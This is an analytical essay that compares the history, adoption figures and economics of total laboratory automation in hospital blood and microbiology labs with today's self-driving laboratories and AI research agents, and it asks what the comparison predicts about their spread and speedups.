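# What the history of clinical laboratory automation predicts about autonomous AI research agents

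## The clinical laboratory and the closed-loop research laboratory

Laboratory automation is the use of machines and software for work that technicians would otherwise do by hand. Hospital laboratories, and the large reference laboratories that test samples for many hospitals, use it mainly for blood tests. Since 1981, some of them have tried to run the whole process, from receiving the tube to reporting the result, with as few people as possible. In this approach, called total laboratory automation (TLA), a conveyor track connects several kinds of analysers to machines that sort, spin, open and store tubes, and software controls the whole system.

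Research laboratories have also begun to automate deciding what to do next. In a closed-loop, or self-driving, laboratory, software uses each result to choose the next experiment and machines carry it out. AI research agents are a broader group, which includes any AI system that plans and carries out several steps of research, with or without physical equipment. The people who build these systems expect them to speed up science a great deal, and some expect them to make major discoveries without human help. Blood-testing laboratories have published figures on their costs, errors and staffing for decades. Those figures can help test these expectations, to the extent that the two kinds of laboratory resemble each other.

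### One tube of blood

When a doctor orders a potassium test for a patient on a ward through the hospital's ordering system, the total testing process begins. The term covers every step from ordering a test and drawing blood to the doctor's use of the result. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* (Mrazek, Lippi and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps in order.

The steps between drawing a patient's blood and measuring it make up the preanalytical phase. A phlebotomist checks the patient's identity, fills a tube of the right type, labels it at the bedside and turns it over several times to mix the blood with the additive inside. A porter or a pneumatic tube system then takes it to the laboratory. Rough transport can burst fragile blood cells, which leak potassium and make the potassium result falsely high. On arrival the tube is logged in the laboratory information system,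 the database that holds orders and results. A centrifuge spins it to separate the cells from the liquid. If the test needs serum, the blood has to clot first, because strands of fibrin can otherwise block the analyser's needle. A person or a machine uncaps the tube, sorts it by the tests ordered and, if several instruments need the blood, divides it into smaller portions. An optical check shows whether burst cells, bile pigment or fat will interfere with the measurement.

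In the analytical phase, the analyser draws up a little of the liquid, measures the potassium and sends the number to the information system. At intervals the laboratory also performs quality control (QC) by measuring samples of known value to see whether the instrument has drifted. The laboratory must hold back patients' results while the control is out of range.

In the postanalytical phase a technologist or a program compares the number with the range found in healthy people, with the limits that call for an urgent message to the ward, and with the patient's own earlier results. If software rules release the result and no person looks at it, the laboratory has used autoverification. A rule may also order a further test automatically when the first result meets a set condition, which is reflex testing. The doctor reads the report, interprets it and decides what to do. The tube goes into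 storage, where the laboratory can find it again if the doctor wants something else measured. (The boundary between the last two phases is not quite settled. *Development of a virtual classroom for pre-analytical phase of laboratory medicine*, a paper on teaching medical students, counts the technical check of a result as part of the analytical phase.)

An analyser on its own automates only the middle of this sequence. Someone still has to carry the tube, spin it, open it, load it and take it away. In modular automation, a laboratory buys a separate machine for one of those tasks or for one group of analysers. A track connects these machines. Mukherjee, Lambert and colleagues (2026) write in *Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics* that present systems handle receipt, sorting, centrifugation, decapping, dividing, routing to the right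 analyser, storage and retrieval. *When Brownian Motion Meets Clinical Laboratory Automation* calls this "fire-and-forget", meaning that staff load the samples and the platform identifies and processes them, except for samples that fail its requirements, for instance because of a mistake in the electronic request. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that even in advanced installations, people push the carts, load and unload instruments, deal with irregular specimens and sort out the exceptions.

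The word "total" in "total laboratory automation" refers only to work done inside the laboratory, and even there it overstates. Doctors order the test and interpret the result outside the laboratory. *Evaluating laboratory request forms submitted to haematology and blood transfusion departments* recounts that George Lundberg named the whole circuit the brain-to-brain loop, because it starts in the doctor's brain with the choice of a test and returns there with the result.

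### One cycle of a closed-loop laboratory

In a closed-loop research laboratory, software also chooses the experiments and interprets the results. Ross King, who works at Cambridge and at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, built two early machines of this kind, Adam and Eve. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) divides the cycle into seven steps. The system represents what it knows, selects an experiment, translates it into a protocol that machines can run, runs it, collects and analyses the data, updates its model or hypotheses, and starts again.

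*Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic laboratory at Berkeley that works with real powders. It sits inside a nitrogen-filled glovebox because air would ruin the materials. The researchers set the goal of finding lithium halide spinels that conduct lithium ions well. These spinels are a family of crystals that might serve as the solid electrolyte in a battery. From there, the work runs in a cycle.

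1. Agents built on a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, read the results of earlier samples and propose a new composition. One agent may also set the firing temperature. For the others a fixed rule sets it at three quarters of the average melting point of the ingredients.
2. Robots weigh out the powders, which takes about 19 minutes per sample, and mix them for about 20.
3. A furnace heats the mixture. An average heating cycle lasts 21 hours.
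4. Robots grind the product and prepare it for X-ray diffraction, in about 37 minutes. A person seals it under plastic film before it goes to the diffractometer outside the glovebox.
5. The diffraction pattern indicates which crystals the powder contains. A partly manual second test presses the powder into a pellet and measures its conductivity.
6. Both results join the dataset, the agents read it, and the next round begins.

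The team write that full automation was technically feasible, but that they kept the manual steps for reasons of cost, robustness and flexibility. Over 352 samples, the share with both good conductivity and high purity rose from 1.33% of the agents' first 75 proposals to 5.33% of their last 75. This result is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because the rise is only from one sample to four.

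Apart from the agents, much of this would look familiar to the manager of a hospital track. Software moves small containers between stations, the slowest machine limits the pace, and people work where the automated sections meet. The amount of equipment is comparable too. *AlabOS* (2024) describes the control software of the original A-Lab, the Berkeley group's earlier laboratory for air-stable powders, and lists 28 devices of 16 types. But a hospital track delivers its results to a doctor, while here they go back to the software that picks the next sample.

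### King's four categories

Writers on automated science use "AI scientist" for very different things, and King proposes four categories to keep them apart.

| Category | What the system does | Physical work | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scientific assistant | Supports single research activities under close human direction | People do it | Tools for literature search, coding or data analysis |
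| Agentic scientific system | Plans and carries out research in many steps on a computer | Not required | The AI Scientist (2024), a program that takes a machine-learning idea through to a written paper |
| Self-driving laboratory | Chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments within a defined domain | Machines do it | Eve, the A-Lab |
| AI Scientist | Forms hypotheses, tests them and revises its theories | Machines do it, unless the experiment is computational | Adam |

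The program called The AI Scientist does not qualify as an AI Scientist under this scheme, because it works only in software and, in King's view, its insights stay close to the code it starts from. The scheme does not include total laboratory automation. King calls an automated laboratory self-driving only if the selection and interpretation of experiments are part of a closed feedback loop. A hospital track leaves both to doctors, with the small exception of reflex testing.

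King has a stake in the definitions, because they make Adam the ancestor of AI Scientists and Eve the ancestor of self-driving laboratories. They are still useful, and King applies them strictly to current work. King says present systems usually operate in domains that people chose, with instruments, materials and permitted actions largely fixed in advance. A yeast study from King's own group, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the fourth category. It joined language-model agents to automated cell culture and to metabolomics, the measurement of the small molecules in cells. King told Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, that even there people remain essential for setting research priorities, judging wider significance and overseeing the ethics.

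### Fixed tests and open questions

The comparison between the two laboratories is weakest when it comes to checking results against a known answer. Nobody knows a patient's potassium before the analyser measures it, but the clinical laboratory can buy a control sample whose potassium is known and run it on the same instrument the same morning. In proficiency testing, an outside body sends samples whose values the laboratory does not know, then scores its results. Both checks depend on a fixed menu of tests. The laboratory will measure potassium tomorrow by the same method it used today, and so will hundreds of others.

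A laboratory that tries to make a new compound cannot buy such a sample. The A-Lab's first major paper, published in *Nature* in 2023, reported 41 successful syntheses, and outside researchers doubted both the identification of the compounds and their novelty. *Author Correction*, by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, reports a manual re-analysis of the diffraction patterns. It removed one compound that had slipped into the training data, confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 and left four as inconclusive because diffraction alone could not settle them. It also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. A rate of 36 in 40 may well be good for work of this kind. But a clinical laboratory can estimate its error rate before it reports to anyone, whereas the A-Lab's figure came out only after public objections, the re-analysis and a further round of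 peer review.

How well software-only agents can check their work depends on the field. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) notes that in mathematics and program search, a computer can check a candidate answer with negligible effort, often immediately. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Compared with any hospital's control sample, the available check is therefore better for an agent that writes formal proofs and worse for one that proposes drug targets.

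Research procedures also change, often from one month to the next. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing self-driving laboratories can run only the procedures their engineers built in, and that each new experiment requires more manual engineering. The paper describes a system of agents that builds the missing capability itself. The system uses photographs and equipment details to make a digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory, where it works out robot movements before refining them on the real machines. In the main demonstration, it made cadmium sulfide quantum dots, tiny light-emitting crystals, in a 96-well plate. It wrote a protocol of 236 commands for a pipetting robot, then took the plate through 19 robotic stages to be sealed and read. A person supplied the starting information and approved the plan.

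Reasoning through every movement was too slow for chemistry, so once the agent finds a method that works, it writes it as a fixed script and tests it repeatedly. The agent steps in again only if something departs from the script. The system thus adds methods to its menu and then runs them much as a clinical laboratory runs its tests. The evidence is still early. The chemistry demonstration covers one plate, and the coordination of several robots across workstations took place in simulation.

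### The claims to be judged

Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, from mid-2026, puts the A-Lab's pace at roughly 100 times that of a human researcher. The wording is the reporter's, set among quotations from Gerbrand Ceder, the materials scientist who runs the lab, and the article gives no baseline. The size of the speedup depends heavily on which steps are timed. On the glovebox platform, each sample needs about 76 minutes of robot work and 21 hours in a furnace, and automation does not shorten the heating. With two furnaces that hold six samples each, the platform can finish at most about 14 samples a day. A hundredfold gain would have to come mainly from working at night, running samples in parallel and shortening the wait between one result and the next attempt. Hospitals also have trouble timing the whole process. Mrazek and colleagues report that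 they often time a test only from the tube's arrival to the release of the result, because nobody recorded the times of the steps before and after.

Jason Kelly, chief executive of Ginkgo Bioworks, told Scientific American that automation in Ginkgo's laboratory is roughly where Waymo's driverless cars were five years earlier. Kelly has a commercial interest in the comparison, because Ginkgo builds and sells modular carts with robotic arms that can link more than 100 pieces of equipment. But the comparison has a substantial result behind it. An OpenAI agent connected to Ginkgo's equipment ran more than 36,000 reactions over several rounds and cut the cost of making a protein without living cells by 40% against a published benchmark. Around 2021, Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver in one part of the Phoenix area. Read literally, Kelly's comparison describes a service that works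 within set limits and is about to spread.

King makes the most ambitious claim, that "progress is ahead of schedule" on the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims for AI systems that can automate Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. Faster experiments alone do not establish this. Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of the start-up Lila Sciences, told Scientific American that most discoveries at that level are limited by intelligence, not throughput. If he is right, a laboratory could become 100 times faster without getting any nearer to the goal, and a system that reasons better might reach it first even with slow equipment.

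The long-tail argument runs against all three. A few laboratory procedures, such as cloning genes or moving liquids between plates, happen so often that a dedicated machine pays for itself. Most procedures are rare, fiddly and particular to one project, and together they fill much of a scientist's week. On this view, automation will advance task by task, in order of value, and the tail will have to wait for robots general enough to do skilled manual trades such as plumbing. Scientists who no longer clone genes by hand will spend longer at the microscope. The argument concerns the order in which tasks are automated and does not imply that any task is impossible to automate. Bai and colleagues offer the most direct challenge to it, since the tail would not have to wait if an agent could teach a robot new procedures cheaply. The dispute is about the cost of automating a procedure that a laboratory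 may run only a handful of times, which hospitals seldom have to pay because their test menus are fixed.

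## How total laboratory automation spread from 1981 to today

### Before the conveyor belt

In 1956, the American company Technicon introduced the AutoAnalyzer, a machine that automated blood chemistry tests, according to Naka in *Standardization of laboratory automation systems*. A pump drew measured amounts of sample and reagent through narrow tubing, where they mixed and reacted, and the liquid then flowed past an instrument that measured its colour. *Automation in the Clinical Chemistry Laboratory*, a 1963 article from the Cleveland Clinic, put the practical limit at about 50 specimens an hour, because each run also had to include standards and blanks.

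Each AutoAnalyzer performed only one kind of test. According to Sasaki's *Expectations relating to future laboratory automation systems*, patents kept other companies from copying it, and a single machine cost two to three million yen in Japan. In the 1970s Japanese manufacturers brought out machines that could run several tests together, with each sample reacting in its own small cells. At about the same time, laboratories began to buy computers to control the analysers, organise requests and print reports.

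The work around the measurement changed much less, and at the end of the 1970s people still did most of the carrying, spinning, sorting and storing by hand. *The power of laboratory automation*, from the trade magazine MLO, gives an estimate that the preanalytical phase alone took 60% of the time and effort spent on a specimen.

### Kochi

Masahide Sasaki took charge of the laboratory at Kochi Medical School, a new national institution in south-western Japan, in 1981. Japanese law capped the total number of civil servants, including technicians at national hospitals. Sasaki and colleagues (1998) recall in *Total laboratory automation in Japan past, present and the future* that the Ministry of Education allowed the laboratory 19 technicians for its first three years. National university hospitals, which typically had 600 beds, had 18 to 25 technicians, so Kochi was near the bottom of a group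 that was already short of staff.

Sasaki was shorter of staff positions than of money, since the government helped pay for the equipment. Starting from an empty room, he and the technologists modified commercial analysers so that conveyor belts could feed them. They built a mobile robot to carry racks of tubes and installed one-armed robots at some workstations to do the pipetting. Software sent the doctors' requests to the analysers and collected each patient's results. They named the whole setup the Belt Line System.

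Kochi could not hire anyone to do the work of its conveyor belt. Laboratories that could hire had to compare the cost of the machine with the cost of a technician, and in the United States the technician was often cheaper.

Other Japanese laboratories followed slowly at first. *Development of a Total Automation System for the Clinical Laboratory* (Nishibori and Shiina, 1990) reported that several had installed conveyors and factory robots with great effort, but that something seemed to be holding the idea back. In 1990, at the height of Japan's economic boom, the national medical schools asked the Ministry of Education to pay for automation because they could not get staff, and the ministry readily agreed. Sasaki estimated that about 90% of the 43 national medical school hospitals installed a system, while the 1998 paper gives 72% of national university hospitals. On either figure, most of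 these hospitals adopted conveyor belts in less than a decade.

Many of the systems fitted badly. No manufacturer made every analyser that a laboratory needed, and each company's machines took different racks, so some laboratories bought robots to pass tubes between lines that did not match. The accounting year added to the problem, because hospitals often ordered in September or October and had to take delivery by the end of March. At one site the software handled messages within the laboratory but not the doctors' requests or the printed results. At others an urgent sample had to wait until the routine run had finished, and one laboratory bought separate analysers for emergencies. Some laboratories ended up hiring more people. Sasaki still reports that most of the laboratories became faster and that many needed fewer technologists for routine tests. He was the leading advocate of these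 systems, so his list of their faults is easier to trust than his summary of their benefits.

Jutaro Tadano, another of the four pathologists who built the first Japanese systems, later called the group's work "harmful" in a speech in Seoul, according to *Retrospective on Lab Automation in Japan* (Dark, 2006), a commentary in the trade newsletter The Dark Report. He argued that automation had made tests cheaper, so the national health service paid less for them. Its payment for a panel of ten chemistry tests fell from 4,800 yen in 1986 to 1,300 yen in 2006. Hospitals also cut laboratory budgets. Tadano inferred the cause largely from the timing, and the health service might have reduced its fees anyway. If he is right, though, much of the saving went to those who paid for the tests, and laboratories had less capital for their next improvement.

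### The American push and the stall

American laboratories were interested in Japanese automation well before any of them bought a Japanese system. The Mayo Clinic negotiated with a Japanese manufacturer in 1988, but the price was high and the company doubted that it could maintain a system in the United States. Dark recalls rumors between 1991 and 1993 that MetPath and SmithKline Beecham Clinical Laboratories, two national testing companies, would automate fully. Many people in the industry believed that competitors who did not follow would suffer. Manufacturers marketed the idea heavily and cited Japan as proof. By 1996 the two companies had three systems between them. Around 1997, Beth Israel Hospital in New York installed a Japanese transport line, and a laboratory in South Bend, Indiana, followed with a complete system from Hitachi.

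In January 1999, The Dark Report's *Total Laboratory Automation* called the technology "DOA" (dead on arrival) in the American market. After about five years of marketing, only a handful of sites were running it. MetPath and SmithKline Beecham shut down two of their three systems without replacing them.

In *Push for patient safety is nudge for automation*, an article for CAP Today, the magazine of the College of American Pathologists, Felder (2003) recalls that some early track installations did not save enough to give their owners the return they needed. Hospitals in Asia had the advantage of high volume. According to Dark's newsletter, hospitals of 1,000 beds or more were common there, usually with an outpatient clinic of similar size attached, which was one reason their laboratories looked at automation years before American ones did.

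Software added to the cost of automation. A track has its own control program, which must exchange data with the laboratory information system. Skjei (2002), *Automation takes on fine details, bigger picture*, describes what happens when a doctor adds a test to blood already in storage. The storage software may hold the tube's exact position and the amount left in it, but if it cannot pass these on, a person has to go and look. A programmer could write a connection for one hospital at great expense, but it would be of little use at the next because the industry had barely begun to agree on a common format. HL7, the main standard for exchanging medical data, gained a chapter on laboratory automation only around 2000. A laboratory that replaced an analyser might have to pay for the connection again, according to MLO's *Integrated automated task targeted analyzer systems*, which also describes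 early tracks that carried a tube around the whole laboratory to reach one or two machines.

Other laboratories had problems that did not call for a full track. Kaiser Permanente's regional laboratory in Berkeley, California, ran 12 million tests a year. *Breaking bottlenecks at the front end* (Paxton, 2000) reports that when its managers studied the work in 1997, they traced the delay to a single task, sorting 12,000 tubes a day by hand, which took a shift and a half. Charles Hawker, who ran automation at ARUP Laboratories, a large reference laboratory in Utah, describes how the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston calculated what automation would save and could not justify buying it. It then saved a significant amount by reorganising the laboratory. In *Clinical Laboratory Automation*, Hawker warns that automating a poor process does not fix it.

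### Recovery in smaller pieces

In July 2002 Skjei reported that automation was "slowly succeeding" in American laboratories, in the form of modules for particular tasks. A year later Felder wrote that the largest laboratories wanted complete tracks, while most medium and small ones wanted a few analysers joined together or a machine for one job. CAP Today listed 20 systems from 15 vendors that year.

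The modules worked because they removed waiting. Ralph Dadoun, who directed the automation of St. Mary's Hospital Center in Montreal, explained this to Skjei using the example of a centrifuge. A technologist brings a rack of tubes, sees that the machine has six minutes left to run, and leaves to do something else. When the run ends, the centrifuge stands idle until the technologist returns. An automated loader starts the next batch within a minute or so. Similar gaps between all the steps make the time to a result long and erratic. After St. Mary's automated, 80% of its 2,400 daily specimens needed little or no human attention, and doctors' phone calls to the laboratory fell by about 80%.

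Abington Memorial Hospital, a 510-bed hospital near Philadelphia, had a mid-sized laboratory that was approaching three million results a year, with growth of about 7% a year. Technologists were hard to find, and the administration was reluctant to approve more posts. Sasaki had faced similar staffing limits in 1981, though his came from a law. According to its account in MLO, the hospital used an 18-foot track to connect two chemistry analysers and two immunoassay analysers, which use antibodies to measure hormones and similar substances. Staff still spun and opened the tubes by hand. The number of serum tubes handled each day fell by 37% from 1,377, because one tube could now serve both kinds of analyser. The median time from receipt to result fell from 101 minutes to 52.

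Mergers supplied the specimen volume that single hospitals had lacked. The North Shore–Long Island Jewish system in New York planned for seven hospitals to send almost two thirds of their specimens to one core laboratory with a full track. Growth could also supply that volume. Green Cross, a commercial laboratory in Seoul, automated after its workload rose by 8% a year and its separate instruments reached their limit in 2004.

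Felder, a professor who ran a medical automation research centre, also thought it ironic that the wish to reduce errors seemed to be doing more to sell automation than the prospect of cutting labour, which vendors had promoted for a decade. That was one observer's judgement, and the hospitals that explained their decisions to the trade press talked more about staff and turnaround time.

### How many laboratories

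Nobody has kept a continuous count of laboratories with total automation. The figures below come from different bodies that use different definitions. Only the South Korean figure, from Nam and Park's *Revolutionizing Laboratory Practices*, comes with the number of institutions of each type that could have automated. An Italian survey published in 2017 covered how laboratories handled samples, and Siemens Healthineers, which makes automation systems, surveyed American laboratory directors in 2018.

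| Place and date | Laboratories with automation | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2005 | About 525, some two thirds with full tracks | Washington G-2 Reports, a trade publisher, in Hawker |
| China, end of 2005 | 7 with significant automation | A laboratory director in Beijing, in Dark's newsletter |
| United States, 2010 | More than 1,100 with total or partial systems | CAP Today, in Hawker |
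| Italy, 2017 | About half of those surveyed, partial or total | Italian survey |
| United States, 2018 | Nearly 70% of directors had large-scale automation or planned it | Siemens Healthineers, a manufacturer |
| South Korea, 2024 | 115 institutions with full tracks | Nam and Park |

The American number doubled in five years, if the two counts are comparable. The second leaves out about 575 systems that handle only blood counts, and it is unclear whether the first did too. The United States has more than 5,000 hospitals, so 525 automated laboratories was roughly one for every ten hospitals. But 32% of the 188 respondents to the 2005 survey behind that estimate had automation, which suggests that automated laboratories were more likely to reply. Of the respondents with automation, 3% said that it had not lived up to their expectations, but a laboratory that had switched its track off would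 probably not have been counted in that group of respondents. The Siemens figure is the least reliable, because it counts plans as well as installations and comes from a company that sells the product.

In Korea, 36 of the 47 tertiary hospitals (77%), the large ones that take the most difficult cases, ran a full track in 2024. So did 58 of the 331 general hospitals (18%) and 21 of the 52 commercial laboratories and check-up centres (40%). Around 1997, Sasaki reported that many people expected automation in most clinical laboratories by 2010. Fourteen years after that date, about a quarter of the institutions that Nam and Park counted in Korea, one of the countries keenest on automation, had a full track.

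### Microbiology

Chemistry laboratories had been automating for half a century before microbiology began in earnest. The basic method in microbiology is to spread a specimen on a plate of nutrient jelly, keep the plate warm until colonies of microbes grow, pick out the suspicious ones, identify them and test which antibiotics stop them. Almost every step needed a trained eye or hand, and specimen containers varied far more than blood tubes do. Nathan Ledeboer, who directed the microbiology laboratory at Dynacare in Milwaukee, told Paxton (2014) that some clients sent urine in containers with metal caps that the machine could not grip, so the laboratory set up a group to standardise the containers.

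Two inventions made the change possible. One, according to *Impacts of the advancement in artificial intelligence on laboratory medicine* (2024), was digital photography of the plates, which lets a technologist read a culture on a screen while the plate stays in the incubator. The other was MALDI-TOF, a form of mass spectrometry that identifies a microbe from its proteins. It replaced various biochemical tests with one standard procedure, for which a machine could prepare the samples.

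Cost then slowed adoption. A manufacturer of chemistry analysers can recover the price of the machine by selling reagents for it. Ledeboer said this hardly works in microbiology, because a culture plate cost about 20 cents and no laboratory wanted to pay three or four dollars for one. Hospitals therefore had to find $2 million to $5 million for a full line, and laboratories competed for that money with requests for scanners and surgical robots, which earned back their cost much sooner. Ledeboer expected the market to consist mainly of hospitals with 500 beds or more. In January 2014, Kiestra, the most established system, was in at least 38 laboratories, the first of them since 2006, but no American laboratory had finished installing a system of any make.

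Some microbiologists doubted that total automation was worth the trouble. Steven Dallas, who ran the laboratory of a 500-bed county hospital in San Antonio, objected that "total" automation covered only growing cultures, which was 60 to 80% of the work, and that the robots were automating a method from the last century. Ledeboer similarly asked whether genetic sequencing might replace culture while laboratories were still paying for the robots.

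Automated culture systems have lasted, but they still have limits. Three major systems were on sale in 2014. By 2023, *Laboratory automation, informatics, and artificial intelligence* listed two, BD Kiestra and WASPLab. Mukherjee and colleagues report that most systems still do not pick colonies, prepare stained slides or read specimens containing several microbes. They also describe a regional hospital that identified microbes up to 19 hours sooner after standardising its culture procedures and then installing a track. Mismatched equipment has become a problem again. *Total laboratory automation-based monitoring processes* (2026) notes that the devices on a microbiology line rarely come from one manufacturer, and that no specific recommendations exist for checking their quality when they run together.

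### The position in 2025 and 2026

Automation is now routine in chemistry and immunoassay. *Automation in value-based laboratory medicine* (Gruson, Zima and Plebani, 2026) describes its expansion into genetic tests and mass spectrometry, which have traditionally needed a lot of skilled handling. The paper lists price, space, the risk of breakdown and the difficulty of connecting to old computer systems as obstacles, much as writers did in 2002. Five companies took about 93% of global sales revenue in 2022, and some of their tracks, such as Roche's, generally accept only the maker's own instruments.

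Mukherjee and colleagues expect laboratories to link islands of automation with robot arms and mobile robots that can work beside people, which may replace the single track. Several of them work for a robotics company, Robotic Assistant, so they have a commercial interest in this forecast. They admit that the evidence on mobile robots in clinical laboratories is thin and often comes from vendors. In one of the few better-supported cases, Gentofte Hospital in Denmark used two robot arms to load and sort blood samples, and still delivered more than 90% of results within an hour while the number of samples rose by 20%.

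### Whether software spreads faster

Laboratories automated single tasks first, and after more than 40 years, full automation tracks are still found mainly in large laboratories. Leung (2017) writes in *The Trials of Implementing Lab Automation Systems* that a laboratory takes on a new automation system only once every 5 to 15 years, after long planning. This slow pace predicts very little about AI research agents that work only on a computer, because they need no floor space or capital budget and their makers can improve them overnight for every user at once.

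The reply attributes the delay to hardware, but Japan's national hospitals bought a great deal of hardware quickly once someone else paid for it and they could not hire staff. American laboratories could buy the same machines but held back because the savings were doubtful. If this reading is right, an agent will spread as fast as its users come to believe it is worth the money, and many people with money now believe that. Quality may suffer under those conditions, as it did in Japan, where the hospitals bought in a hurry and some of them could not run an urgent test.

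Software also held the track back, because each hospital needed its own connections between machines. This obstacle has weakened more than any of the others. The agents of Bai and colleagues already write working protocols for equipment that nobody had programmed for the task, which is harder than writing a one-off interface between two databases. Racks that do not fit and caps that a robot cannot grip will take longer to solve. Research laboratories gain more from extra capacity than hospitals do. A hospital tests the blood that doctors send, so a faster track mostly saves labour, whereas a research group can nearly always think of more experiments to run.

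Most researchers may therefore use physical automation without owning it. Small hospitals often never bought a track and instead sent their tubes to a core laboratory that had one. The OpenAI agent similarly ran its reactions on Ginkgo's equipment. If that arrangement becomes common, the number of automated research laboratories could stay low for years while they run a growing share of experiments.

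## Cost, volume and when automation pays

How often the work recurs largely determines whether a laboratory should buy a machine, rent time on someone else's or do the work by hand. A laboratory pays for automation once, before the first run, and saves on every run afterwards, so it gains only if it does enough runs for the savings to exceed the cost.

### The break-even formula

The number of runs at which the two are equal is

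runs needed = setup cost ÷ (manual cost per run − automated cost per run).

If an automated run costs as much as a manual one, no volume will ever pay for the setup.

Suppose an automation engineer takes 40 hours to get a moderately complex protocol working on a liquid handler, a robot that moves measured amounts of liquid between tubes and plates. At $100 an hour, the setup costs $4,000. That adds $0.40 to the cost of each run if the laboratory does 10,000 identical runs, but $80 if it does only 50, in which case a person with a pipette is probably cheaper. If a run costs $50 by hand and $10 on the robot, the laboratory saves $40 per run and recovers the $4,000 after 100 runs.

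The 40 hours go into details that a person at a bench handles without thinking. The engineer specifies every transfer, enters the position and dimensions of every plate and rack, and tunes the suction speed, the pauses and a dozen other settings for each liquid. Water is easy, but syrupy glycerol takes a lot of trial and error. A protocol unlike any the engineer has seen can take weeks.

A laboratory must also recover the price of the machine, roughly $40,000 to $100,000 for a liquid handler. At $70,000 and a saving of $40 a run, that takes 1,750 runs, which can be of many different protocols. A laboratory therefore needs enough total work to justify the machine and enough repeats of each protocol to justify programming it. Hospitals run fixed menus of tests, so they have enough repeats, and their difficulty is the price of the equipment.

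### What hospitals got back

Hawker used several published cases to judge whether total automation gave a reasonable return in North America. The cases report labour in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is the work of one full-time employee.

| Laboratory | Volume | Labour saved | Financial return |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Shore–Long Island Jewish, New York | Almost two thirds of the specimens from seven hospitals | 49 FTEs, 15% of staff | No figure |
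| Centralized Laboratory Services, New York | 7.2 million tests a year | No figure | Payback in 3 years, projected |
| University of Texas Medical Branch, Galveston | No figure | 30 FTEs, 25% of staff, projected | $2.35 million, projected |
| ARUP, Utah | Fivefold growth in 12 years | 131 FTEs | Payback in 5.4 years |
| St. Mary's, Montreal | 73% growth | 27% fewer hours worked | No figure |

Some of these savings were only forecasts. Hawker lists the 49 North Shore posts as saved, but they were a projection, according to the notes to the same slide. Galveston, which reorganised instead of buying automation, had forecast savings of about $78,000 per post.

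ARUP's case is the strongest, but its 131 posts were probably ones it never had to fill. Between 1998 and 2009, its workload rose from 200,000 to 949,000 specimens a month, while output per technical employee roughly doubled. Unless each specimen came to need far fewer tests, ARUP must have had about twice as many technical staff in 2009 as in 1998.

*Benefits Derived from Full Laboratory Automation in Microbiology*, which compares four laboratories, distinguishes direct savings from cost avoidance. Direct savings are the posts a laboratory had before automation minus the posts it has afterwards. Cost avoidance is the extra staff that growth would have required at the old rate of work. If a laboratory with one post grows by half and still has one post after automation, it has avoided adding half a post but has made no direct savings. Growth therefore matters as much as size, because a growing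 laboratory can save by not hiring, whereas one with a steady workload has to cut staff.

*The effects of total laboratory automation* (Sarkozi, Simson and Ramanathan, 2003) provides the longest record, covering the chemistry department of one American hospital from 1965 to 2000. Results per employee rose almost tenfold, from 10,600 to 104,558 a year, and the cost of a test fell from $0.79 to $0.15 in constant 1965 dollars. The robotic system that prepared and carried the tubes ran only for the last three of those years, so most of the gain must have come from better analysers. The study is good evidence that mechanising a fixed menu of tests pays over decades, but much weaker evidence that the robotic system does.

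*Collaborative Robotic Systems for Pre-Analytical Processing of Biological Specimens* (Komarov, Bochkov and colleagues, 2026) cites an economic analysis of full automation in a general hospital's laboratory that put payback at 4.75 years, close to ARUP's earlier figure. Such periods are long for equipment that laboratories replace every 5 to 15 years. They are also longer than the two years or less that drug company managers generally considered good, according to *Managing laboratory automation in a changing pharmaceutical industry* (1995). One small workstation was expected to pay for itself in six to nine months from savings in analysts' time alone.

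Komarov and colleagues work at the largest public laboratory in Russia, which performs more than 120 million tests a year. They argue that even there, full automation does not always make economic sense. They installed small robot arms for single tasks, including 31 that only take caps off tubes, and report 87% less labour for the steps they automated. The robot was more precise than people at dividing liquid into small tubes, but people were 42.5% faster.

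### Costs and benefits outside the estimate

A laboratory can easily miscalculate the cost of an automated run. Craig (1983), in *Cost-benefit parameters in evaluating automation*, recommends counting everything a laboratory spends to produce one reportable result: labour, reagents (including waste), quality control, glassware and repeated tests. Craig worked for Du Pont, which had an instrument business, but the method does not favour the seller. A machine that runs cheap tests but often has to repeat them will look worse by this method than by the price of a single test.

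Other costs come from fitting the machine into the building and the routine. Hawker's talk includes a consultancy's list of reasons automation projects fail, and several concern costs the buyer did not expect. The machine needs supplies, maintenance, floor space and people to run it, and the building may need alterations. Staff also have to invent workarounds where the machine meets manual work. ARUP included facility improvements and new software in its 5.4-year payback, which partly explains why that looks slow beside the three years Centralized Laboratory Services projected.

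A poor process can waste the whole investment in automation. In one timing study that Hawker presents, specimens that arrived at 9:30 in the evening waited a median of 6 hours and 40 minutes after sorting for someone to collect them. A faster sorting machine would have made that wait longer, while changing the collection times would have cost almost nothing.

A single process for every tube can also slow down the urgent ones. *Impact of total laboratory automation and analyzer integration on D-dimer turnaround time*, from October 2026, describes a university hospital that used to spin emergency samples for two minutes at high speed. Its new track spun every sample for ten minutes. The median wait for a D-dimer result, which helps doctors rule out a blood clot, rose from 45 minutes to 57. The longer spin is unlikely to be the whole cause of the delay, because results for prothrombin time,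 another clotting test, took about as long as before. Haemoglobin results came faster. The prothrombin and haemoglobin tests ran on analysers connected to the track, while the D-dimer test did not.

The break-even formula can also leave out benefits. *Laboratory Automation in Microbiology* reports on a laboratory that automated its cultures during the COVID-19 pandemic. The average time to a blood culture result fell from 97 hours to 53.5, though automation may not account for the whole drop, because the pandemic changed so much else in the laboratory. The laboratory moved some technical staff to other work, including pandemic testing, but did not reduce their number, so the purchase saved nothing on payroll. Faster results matter to a patient with a bloodstream infection, but the formula has no term for speed. In research, speed may be the main reason to buy automation.

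### Protocols that run only a few times

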